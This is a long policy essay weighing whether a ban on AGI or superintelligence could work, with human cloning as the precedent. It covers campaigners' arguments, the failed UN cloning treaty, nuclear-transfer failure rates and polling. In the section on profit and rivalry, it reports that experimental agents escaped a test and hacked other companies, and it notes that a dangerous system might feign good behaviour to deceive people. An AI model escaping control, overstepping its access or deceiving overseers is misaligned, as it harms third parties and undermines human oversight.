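# "Ban AGI like we banned human cloning": the argument from prohibited technologies

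## The argument and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can, although definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to prohibit one or both, because nobody knows how to control such systems and losing control could lead to human extinction. Critics often reply that a ban would be futile because companies and states will build anything so profitable and powerful. Some campaigners answer by pointing to human cloning, which the world declined to pursue even though it looked feasible and lucrative.

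"Cloning" covers two practices. Reproductive cloning would create a child who is a genetic copy of a living or dead person. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, makes cloned human embryos for stem cells or study, without intending a birth. Both can use nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep, in which a researcher replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. When campaigners say that humanity refused to clone people, they mean reproductive cloning.

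### Leahy and Tegmark

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, an early group working on large language models, and then ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. He gave the fullest version of the argument in a late 2024 episode of the podcast Technology and Security, *AI, AGI, tech governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*. Asked how AI might create openings for alliances, Leahy complained that people chuckle politely whenever anyone mentions international treaties, and he cited cloning as the reason they shouldn't. He said scientists worked out that human cloning should be possible long before anyone could do it. They held several conferences, saw a serious risk of disruption and wanted at least a moratorium until people had decided how to handle the technology. Then they built an international treaty. "We don't clone humans," he said. "This is a massive success." He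 hoped that East and West could agree on similar "rules of engagement" for AI, and he cited the bans on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as further cases.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The host of The World asked him in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an October 2025 radio interview, whether regulation was still possible. Tegmark replied that it was historically false that any technology promising enough profit and power must get built. He asked the host to imagine the money in making a million clones of him with improved DNA. He said scientists and the public discussed human cloning in the 1970s, found it disgusting and feared losing control over the species. Cloning "got super stigmatized and eventually banned", he said, adding that the host had presumably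 met no human clones on the street that day.

Tegmark used the same example in a conversation with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, which Blaze Media wrote up in 2025. He called the claim that AI is unstoppable "the number one psy-op trick in the book" and blamed company lobbyists for spreading it. His counterexample was cloning, which he said "became so stigmatized it just didn't happen."

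These versions disagree about what stopped cloning. Leahy credits a treaty. On the radio Tegmark credited disgust, with a ban coming afterwards, and with Beck he gave the credit to disgust alone. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants a law against AI, since a technology that people abandoned out of revulsion is poor evidence for what a law can do. (Leahy's worldwide treaty is also hard to find in the historical record.)

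The slogan "Ban AGI like we banned human cloning" is a paraphrase, and nobody is on record as saying it in those words. In the cloning passage, Leahy proposed that countries decide together what they do and do not want from the century. Tegmark was arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Earlier uses

The comparison is older than the current campaigns. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) named human cloning and biochemical weapons as research that governments had banned or severely restricted on ethical grounds. They cited an earlier proposal by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, to treat AGI research as unethical too. He argued that AGI could make humankind unnecessary and that the systems might suffer. The practical suggestion was a board of AI experts that would review each research proposal and decide whether it was for ordinary AI or might lead to AGI.

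Pistono and Yampolskiy made one of the early appeals to cloning as a precedent, but they thought the board very unlikely to stop AGI outright and more likely to limit or slow it. Their paper, which is about how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, also raises a serious objection, that such a person could get around the rules. One way would be to persuade a single small country, by bribery if need be, to stay out of an AGI-prevention treaty that all the major nations had signed.

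The comparison with cloning reached a much larger audience through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter says, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society," and a footnote gives four examples: human cloning, inheritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

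Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder and executive director, developed the point at length. In his November 2023 essay, "Close the Gates", he argued against "superhuman general-purpose AI" and put cloning first in a list of technologies that humanity had chosen not to develop. In the much longer *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) cited the limits that governments have set on, among other things, nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He also observed that no army has raised cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, though it could probably be done. But he added the caveat, missing from the interviews, that militaries "have chosen not to do this, rather than being prevented by others", and that the record of stopping a major power from developing something it badly wants "isn't great".

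Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made an early use of the cloning example in a forecasting contest rather than as part of a campaign. In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they listed human cloning among technologies that had gone undeployed since the 1990s, to help estimate how often events derail a technology. They gave a 70% chance that, if the technical work went well, regulation would not delay transformative AGI (AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) past 2043. The remaining 30% is for regulation strong enough to cause that delay, which could fall far short of a lasting ban.

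### Three claims in one comparison

People who bring up cloning may be making any of three claims, and the claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim is that profitable technology does not always get built. This is Tegmark's main claim in both interviews, and he directs it at the heads of AI companies. He told The World that they say to him in private that superintelligence is more or less inevitable, and so dangerous that each of them has to be the one to build it. If their reasoning is that whatever pays will be made, a single exception refutes it. Cloning is such an exception only if people could have done it and would have paid for it, and the million copies of a radio host are a thought experiment about demand, not evidence of it. An executive could also concede the point and argue more narrowly that AI in particular is worth too much to too many rivals for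 anyone to stop it. One example from another field is very weak evidence against that claim.

A more ambitious claim is that a ban on AGI would probably work. Tegmark moves towards this claim when he says "We can do it again", and so does Leahy when he goes from cloning to what the great powers could now agree on. The example of cloning is enough to support "can" if the word means only that success is possible. To show that success is likely, a campaigner would need to know how often such attempts succeed, which can't be estimated from one case.

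The obvious complaint is that campaigners choose only the precedents that suit their case. A list of technologies the world gave up makes restraint look normal. A fair count would include the failures, such as the 1899 agreement not to drop explosives from balloons, which did not last once aeroplanes arrived. Even the lists of successes are mixed. The Future of Life Institute's list includes eugenics, which many governments practised for decades before they stopped. Leahy includes nuclear weapons among the things humanity banned, but several countries still have them.

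Aaron Scher, who has proposed a treaty to halt superintelligence, offers what seems the best reply. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* he discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (which, as he described it, lets the nuclear states keep their weapons while the rest of the world gets help with nuclear power), the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He said governments have done things like this before "to some extent", but cautioned against concluding that the treaty would be normal or that anyone fully knows how to carry it out. Hand-picking examples doesn't weaken such a limited claim, but it greatly weakens a claim about likelihood, for which the campaigners have so far offered examples rather than a count.

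The remaining claim is that the cloning ban is a model to copy. Leahy comes closest to making it, because he describes a sequence that AI could follow, in which scientists foresee the danger, meet and call a halt, and governments then write a treaty. Pistono and Yampolskiy also made a version of it, with their review board for research proposals. Tegmark does not make this claim, and Aguirre mostly doesn't either. Aguirre's plan is to cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and his model for the cap is enriched uranium, another scarce and expensive input that inspectors can count.

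### The nuclear alternative

Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US executive director of ControlAI, an advocacy group that lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence. His leading comparison has also changed, at least in one long interview, a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast titled *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. He said there that trying to build superintelligence should be a crime, just as trying to build a nuclear bomb is, even if the attempt fails. Under his proposal, the United States and China would each check that the other was complying.

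His employer, ControlAI, leads with the same comparison, setting the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war in the headline of its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, bases the case for a treaty on self-interest, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has endorsed ControlAI's campaign, reasons similarly in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He writes that if nobody can control the technology, every state stands to lose its sovereignty to it, and every state should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. An argument from states' interests avoids the complaint about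 hand-picked precedents because it does not depend on how often past bans succeeded, but it does depend on governments believing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they also treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as some precedent for verifying that countries comply.

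People drafting treaties understandably prefer arms control as a precedent, because it deals with the difficulties they expect, such as rival states, inspections and cheating. But it is a much weaker example of success than cloning. Browne himself treats the nuclear age as a warning, eighty years in which statecraft and luck narrowly prevented disaster. Tegmark's question about clones on the street would not work for nuclear weapons, because they exist.

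### From AGI to superintelligence

What campaigners want to stop has changed over the same period. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early 2025 Aguirre wanted to prevent the development of both AGI and superintelligence. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence left out AGI and called only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should lift only once most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it.

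*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the Future of Life Institute's press release, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By August 2026 the institute counted more than 134,000 signatures. A poll it published alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, goes further than the published figure behind it, that only 5% support today's unregulated development.

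Aguirre's essay suggests two reasons for the narrower target. First, "AGI" is a poor term to write into a law. People take it to mean human-level AI, but he asks which humans, at which tasks, and what to do about the abilities in which machines are already ahead. The interviewer on Modern CTO told Leahy he thought AI had already reached that level. A campaign to ban AGI therefore risks demanding a ban on something many people think they use at work. Second, Aguirre separates what governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from the powerful general systems that already exist, which they will have to manage case by case.

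The narrower target also broadens the coalition, since people who want AI for medicine or science can sign. Leahy complains that companies blur this distinction when they respond to worries about superintelligence by asking whether he opposes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. Others who want a halt expect it to be long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that takes the statement as its starting point, would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

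The change makes the campaign more like the cloning precedent in one respect. A country can forbid the birth of cloned children and still let laboratories clone embryos for research, and the campaigners likewise want to forbid superintelligence while keeping useful AI tools. But not all of them think a ban on superintelligence would be enough by itself. Aguirre still wants to prevent AGI as well, because he expects it to improve its own design and sees no barrier that would stop it at the human level. Leahy would regulate the steps that come before superintelligence, above all the use of AI systems to build better AI systems without human input.

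## What stopped human cloning

### From the 1970s to Dolly

Tegmark dates the rejection of human cloning to the 1970s, and the debate had certainly begun by then. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had advocated cloning in 1966, the bioethicist Leon Kass had replied that programmed reproduction would dehumanise people, and in 1971 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, set out the promise and the dangers in The Atlantic. When the debate resumed in 1997, the bioethicist Daniel Callahan remarked that people in the 1970s had already discussed every argument. His remark appears in The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, part of a long report that argues for banning all human cloning. Not everyone found the idea disgusting. The same report quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote in 1972 that cloning could in principle preserve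 "the finest genotypes that arise in our species". Rejecting cloning at the time also didn't require anyone to give anything up, because it was not yet possible to clone a person.

Leahy's account, in which scientists hold conferences and ask for a moratorium, better fits the history of recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1974, leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that let most of the work resume. The technique became the foundation of the biotechnology industry. Biologists call copying a stretch of DNA in this way "cloning" a gene, which may be how the two stories got mixed up. If Asilomar is the real precedent, the precedent is a short pause followed by regulated development, which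 is not what the campaigners want.

Governments began to consider human cloning seriously only after February 1997, when Ian Wilmut's team in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A few laws were older; Germany, for example, had made cloning a human embryo a crime in 1990. Within days of the announcement, President Clinton barred federal agencies from spending money on cloning human beings. That November, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a nonbinding declaration against reproductive cloning.

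The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further in 1998 by adding a protocol against cloning human beings to its convention on biomedicine. The protocol is the closest treaty to the one Leahy describes, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, counted 23 ratifications among the Council's 47 members.

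### The worldwide treaty that failed

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations that covered only reproductive cloning. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), they left out research cloning because they knew that a proposal including it could never win the necessary consensus.

Hardly any government wanted to defend cloning babies, but the treaty talks failed because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. The United States, Costa Rica, Italy, Spain and dozens of others wanted to ban all human cloning. They feared that a treaty banning only the birth of cloned babies would implicitly approve of creating and destroying embryos. Britain, Belgium, China, Japan and others wanted to keep research cloning and could not sign a total ban. Tauer (2004), in *International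 Policy Failures*, blamed the states that insisted on including research in the ban and argued for dealing with reproductive and research cloning separately.

In November 2003, Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, France and Germany voted to postpone their own initiative. Presumably they preferred no treaty for now to the total ban that the other side was promoting. The United States voted against the postponement.

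A year later, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to outlaw human cloning of every kind so far as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that approves of research cloning can read those words as not covering it. The countries that voted no were not endorsing reproductive cloning. Britain, for example, had outlawed it in 2001.

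UNESCO tried again from 2008, according to Langlois, who sat in on several of the meetings. A working group of its expert bioethics committee recommended a binding convention that year, withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010. Government representatives kept resisting, including Germany's, although Germany had helped to start the process. In 2011 the experts' outgoing chair said that agreement would always be impossible because the dispute was really about the moral status of the early embryo. By 2015 both the experts and the government representatives favoured a ban, but UNESCO had not begun to draft one when Langlois published her study in 2017.

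Leahy is therefore wrong about the treaty. States agreed on the outcome they feared most but could not agree on a text, because some of them valued a related activity that uses the same technique. This reason for the failure should worry anyone planning a treaty on AI.

### National laws

The same split defeated every attempt at a federal law in the United States. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* traces the bills from March 1997, days after the news about Dolly, when a congressman proposed a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Republicans generally wanted to outlaw cloned embryos altogether, while Democrats generally wanted to outlaw only placing one in a womb. The House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A narrower bill, aimed only at preventing cloned births, failed in the House in 2007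 by 204 votes to 213.

No federal statute forbids human cloning, even today. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asserted authority over it in a 1998 letter to research institutions. The agency told them that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. It took no further action. The New Atlantis counted seven states that ban all human cloning, ten that ban only cloned births, and more than half that have no law on the subject.

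Elsewhere, more than thirty countries had banned every form of human cloning by 2005, according to the same report. That count leaves out countries such as Britain, Japan and Israel, which forbid cloned births but allow cloning research, so it understates the opposition to cloned births. In 2021, China made implanting a cloned or gene-edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Tegmark's "eventually banned" is therefore true of many countries, but not of the country where he said it.

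### How nuclear transfer works, and how often it fails

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, researchers remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. They then put a body cell, or just its nucleus, into the egg, usually fusing the two with an electric pulse. A chemical or electrical stimulus starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. After five or six days, a successful embryo is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst. Scientists can then break it up to grow stem cells, or could transfer it to a womb.

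Most cloning attempts fail. A skin cell's nucleus has been running the genes a skin cell needs, and the egg has to reset it so that it can build a whole body. The reset is often incomplete, so some of the old genes stay active. Defects in the placenta cause many of the later miscarriages. Wilmut's team made 277 cloned sheep embryos to get Dolly, and about 90% of them died before transfer. The New Atlantis reports that, as of 2010, only about 1 to 3% of transferred cloned animal embryos led to a live birth.

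Monkeys are the best available guide to what would happen if people were cloned. A team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon tried to clone rhesus monkeys in 2010 but got no births. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned by the Dolly method, using cells from a fetus. Their attempts with adult cells went much worse.

| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Result |
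|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1996 (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | One lamb |
| Rhesus monkeys, reported 2010 | 67 | 10 | No births; the last fetus died at 81 days |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | Two healthy births |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018, adult cells | 181 | 42 | Two births; both infants soon died |
| Rhesus monkeys, reported 2024 | 11 | 7 | One male, alive after two years |

The 2024 result looks much better, but the scientists began with 113 embryos and replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo. The adult-cell row is the most relevant to human cloning, because the people anyone talks of copying, like Tegmark's radio host, are adults or at least already born. A team that repeated the results in that row in women would need 42 surrogates and have no surviving child.

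The danger also continues after birth. The New Atlantis cites a survey of studies in which the share of cloned cattle with defects ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 44%. For mice and pigs, the share was typically 10% or less.

### People who tested the norm

Some people have said they would clone a person anyway, and a few have claimed success. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Comparing the child's DNA with the donor's would have shown within days whether the claim was true, but Clonaid never produced the child or a DNA sample. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, announced cloned pregnancies the same year, also without evidence. Given the success rates of cloning at the time, both claims were very unlikely to be true.

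The serious breach came in a neighbouring field, germline editing, which makes heritable changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited three human embryos with the gene-editing tool Crispr, hoping to make the children immune to HIV, and had started pregnancies with the embryos. Mullin (2025), in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, recalls the immediate backlash from scientists, who called the technology far too new for human reproduction. The Chinese authorities charged He with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison. His remains the only publicly known case of babies born from edited embryos, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

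The punishment seemed to have settled the question for some years, until the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) in the summer of 2025 about a new company that would work towards gene-edited babies. NPR described it as the first to announce such plans publicly. The company, later called Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names two more American start-ups with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive describes its work as preclinical and has looked for places to operate abroad, including the United Arab Emirates. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its method on cells in New York by September 2026.

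The science has also advanced. In June 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that researchers at Columbia University had edited early human embryos with unprecedented accuracy. US rules still forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. South Africa's research ethics council put a section on heritable editing into its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and began a wider consultation this October, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

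No company is known to be attempting the same with cloning. The closest to an announcement was in July 2026, when Bryan Johnson, a wealthy campaigner against ageing, said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*, explains that he had a dish of his own adult cells reprogrammed into stem cells. In 2025 Mitalipov's laboratory did carry out the first half of cloning by putting the nuclei of human skin cells into emptied eggs, but the aim was to make usable eggs for infertile people. The researchers got the eggs to discard half of the chromosomes and fertilised them with sperm, so any child would have two genetic parents and would not be a clone.

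### Law, taboo, danger or weak demand

Law, taboo, the danger to mother and child, and a shortage of customers could each explain the absence of human clones, and all four may have contributed. People who say the world banned cloning credit the law. The absence of clones fits all four explanations, but comparing places, periods and technologies can help distinguish them.

The apparent absence of human cloning in US states without a ban is evidence against law as the main cause. In 2013 Mitalipov's team in Oregon became the first to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos. Oregon had no cloning law of any kind, and no federal statute banned cloning. A fertility clinic could have transferred such an embryo to a womb with ordinary equipment. As far as anyone knows, none did, in Oregon or in any other state without a law. But the FDA's letter and the limits on federal money may have discouraged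 the universities and clinics that had the skill, so these states don't show what would have happened without any legal restraint.

Technical difficulty is enough to explain why no one cloned a child in the early years, because even well-funded laboratories could not make the embryos. Britain expressly allowed research cloning from 2001, and California voted in 2004 to put $3 billion into stem cell research, including cloning. Scientists there also had a strong medical motive. Even so, no one grew a cloned human embryo to the blastocyst stage until about 2008, and deriving stem cells from one took another five years. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed to have done this in 2004 and 2005, but he had faked the data.

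Since then the obstacle has been what happens in the womb. Langlois finds that writers on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agree that trying to clone a person now would be wrong because it is unsafe. A reckless person might not care about that. But he would still need a great many eggs and dozens of willing surrogates, and he would probably end up with nothing to show for it. **No ban on human cloning has yet had to restrain anyone who could do it reliably.**

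The effect of taboo is harder to isolate because danger is one reason people find cloning repugnant. Polls have found overwhelming opposition to human cloning for decades. Animals offer a partial comparison. Companies clone pet dogs and horses for paying owners, who evidently accept the failed attempts and the use of surrogates, so something besides technical difficulty holds people back from cloning humans. Germline editing suggests how much a taboo can prevent. Crispr made editing an embryo fairly easy, and within about six years a scientist had used it to make babies despite his profession's clear disapproval. Nobody is known to have followed him in the eight years since, probably because that disapproval and his prison sentence deterred others.

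Demand for cloning looks weak. A couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease could avoid it by cloning one of themselves, but they could also screen their embryos or use a donor's sperm or eggs, both of which are far safer. That leaves people who cannot have a genetic child in any other way, grieving parents, and people who want a copy of themselves or of somebody gifted. Yet a small medical market doesn't guarantee that nobody will try. A 2019 analysis described by Undark estimated that embryo editing could help fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, because screening works for nearly everyone else, but investors have still backed embryo-editing start-ups. One biotech founder told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that the real use of germline editing was enhancement, such as making children smarter. Cloning might appeal to the same customers, since copying a brilliant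 person requires no knowledge of which genes matter. Even so, the market for cloning is far smaller than the one for AGI.

On this evidence, the high failure rate was the main barrier to human cloning, followed by taboo, with law some way behind, though this ranking is tentative. Researchers could test it by surveying infertile couples about whether they would use cloning if it were as safe as ordinary IVF, and by interviewing the few teams with the skill to clone humans about why they have not tried. The best test would come if scientists found a reliable way to clone monkeys from adult cells while the laws stayed the same. If clinics then began offering cloning wherever it was legal, danger had been the main barrier, but if none did, taboo or weak demand would be the better explanation. Embryo editing may provide a similar test sooner, because the technique is improving quickly while most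 of the prohibitions remain in place.

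## Profit, rivalry and the cost of one breach

### Barnett and Colbourn

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that any country that broke a worldwide halt could become extremely rich, so a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Greg Colbourn, who favours an indefinite pause, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that a taboo would be enough once the world accepted that AGI would lead to extinction by default. He asked how many human clones had ever been born in our world, which has no police state, and got a detailed answer. Two years later, Tegmark put much the same question to a radio host, asking how many clones the host had met.

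Barnett conceded that a taboo might hold AI back for decades but thought it unlikely. Several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AGI, and he doubted anyone had ever put that kind of effort into cloning people. The payoff from an AGI that did what its makers wanted would probably be much larger than the payoff from cloning, and would come much sooner. He didn't think many people felt disgust at GPT-4, which is only software. He also doubted the whole world would ever agree about the danger, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous system might behave well at first to deceive people.

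Barnett also had the impression that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training an AGI would eventually cost about $1 million. He based the second figure on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Both numbers are guesses from 2023. Another commenter objected that the AGI figure assumes training methods as good as human learning, and Barnett answered that he had only said "eventually". For now, the leading companies spend vastly more than $1 million on a new model.

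His point about copying is stronger. A second clone needs another egg and another nine-month pregnancy, but a trained AGI is a set of files that anyone who has them can run on other hardware. One rich person might therefore need to succeed only once.

Colbourn had replies to most of this. He argued that respectable opinion can turn against a technology, as it did with eugenics, which was popular in polite society until the Nazis. Disgust at AI might also grow, he thought, once robots could do people's jobs. He largely conceded the objection about the lack of agreement on the danger. He called it "a massive problem", like asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before Covid deaths had begun to mount. He hoped governments would not need a "warning shot", meaning a catastrophe with many casualties.

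A far milder warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental agents had escaped from a test and hacked several other companies. When reporters asked President Trump about the hacks, in remarks broadcast on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said the government was looking at controls, but he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China. "Whoever wins with AI is going to win," he said. The hacks did little harm, so they are a weak test of Colbourn's idea, but Trump's answer showed no sign of a taboo.

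More fundamentally, Colbourn argued that Barnett had misdescribed the temptation. He said a country that held back from building AGI would be refraining from suicide, which should be much easier than refraining from getting rich. If a country did get rich from AGI without disaster, he added, it would have solved the control problem and the pause could end. Barnett asked whether American growth of 5, 8 or 10% a year would prove Colbourn wrong. Colbourn said he didn't think AI could push growth above 10% for more than a year before a catastrophe.

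This reply works well for the last step to an uncontrollable system, but companies get there gradually. They earn money from each model along the way and can reasonably expect the next one to earn more without killing anyone. Cloning offered no comparable income along the way, since a failed pregnancy earned nothing.

### Who would have paid for clones

Tegmark's case that cloning was lucrative rests on the million clones he described to The World, and it isn't clear who would pay him for them. Clones would be people, so nobody could legally sell them or keep their wages. The only lawful income would be fees from people who wanted a cloned child, and demand for that looks weak. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, "No one's really suggested any good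 reason for doing it."

Suppose, though, that an investor could collect the clones' earnings. At $10 million each, the bottom of Barnett's range, a million clones would cost $10 trillion, not counting food and education. The price would surely fall with practice, but clones would still take about twenty years to grow up. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a dollar that arrives in twenty years is worth 15 cents today.

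Clones might also disappoint. *Taking Clones Seriously*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the most exceptional people probably had exceptional luck as well as exceptional genes, and cloning copies only the genes. But the essay also notes that average IQ scores have risen over time, so a modern clone of someone born in 1903 might outscore the original.

The LessWrong post *Ask LW* sides with Tegmark. It suggests that whoever cloned a person first would get a lot of money and publicity, which would help fund another biotech venture. That is plausible for the first clone but not for the thousandth, and the prize is much smaller than the one Tegmark described. Cloning might have supported some expensive clinics, but there is little reason to think it would have become a major industry.

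AI was attracting far more money even before the current boom. A commenter on Barnett's essay, citing Stanford, put investment in AI at $91 billion for 2022 alone. California's $3 billion for stem cell research covered the whole field, of which cloning was a small part. Returns on AI also come quickly, since an investor can expect a noticeably better product within a year. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

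The money also buys political influence, whereas cloned births never had an industry to lobby for them. In a late 2025 debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark said Washington had more AI lobbyists than fossil fuel and farming lobbyists combined.

Tegmark has a better argument about profit than the one about a million clones. In his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he says that "tool AI", meaning AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals, can provide almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and self-driving cars. AGI would add little for now, so we would lose much less from a ban than its critics suppose.

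Something similar did happen in research cloning. *‘A real mystery’* (Greely, 2020) notes that scientists had found another way to make stem cells from an adult, by reprogramming ordinary cells, which cast doubt on the value of cloned embryos. This substitute weakened one of the main reasons for getting good at cloning. But reprogramming cells doesn't teach anyone to clone a baby, whereas the companies that sell AI tools use the same chips, staff and models to pursue AGI, so customers who want only the tools also help fund that pursuit.

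### What people tell pollsters

Barnett's point about disgust is partly testable. Gallup has regularly asked roughly 1,000 American adults whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or morally wrong, and since 2001 more than 80% have usually called it wrong. The question doesn't mention safety, so people are condemning the act itself.

Pollsters tend to ask about superintelligence conditionally. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The 64% who opposed superhuman AI thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute separated these two groups for "expert-level" AI, which is nearer to AGI, and found that 40% wanted a halt until there was proof, while only 17% wanted it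 never to be developed. The full report on the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) adds that a majority expects superhuman AI to arrive anyway. A taboo works partly because people assume that nobody respectable will break it, and most Americans seem to assume the opposite about AI.

The AI Policy Institute shows how much depends on the alternatives. It polled 1,007 likely voters through online panels in June 2026, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The same voters then chose between policies:

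| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The ban would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. That is only slightly stricter than the statement 82% had agreed with, yet 21% chose it when they could have safety standards instead. Most of these voters seem to want somebody to make AI safe, and will accept a ban if the alternative is nothing. Campaigners can fairly call that support for a conditional prohibition, but it is very different from the revulsion that Tegmark credits with stopping cloning.

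The Future of Life Institute is campaigning for a ban, so its findings need outside support, and Gallup's polling supports them on the general mood. Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. In a separate survey, Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and reported that young adults are growing more negative about the technology even as they adopt it. Opponents of cloning never had to give up anything they used, but many people who worry about AI are also its customers. A ban on products they rely on would test their opinions much more than a poll can.

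### The rival state

Trump's worry about coming second to China is the usual objection to any ban. Barnett made the general argument by analogy with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would all gain from a minimum tax on capital, but havens persist because each one profits by staying out, and AGI would be worth far more to a country than being a tax haven. A commenter answered that dictators want to stay in power and wouldn't risk losing it to a superintelligence, so AGI is more like a biological weapon, which is dangerous even to its owner. Barnett replied that governments do take such risks. They burn fossil fuels while acknowledging the dangers, and Vladimir Putin has tried to expand Russia's power at considerable risk to himself.

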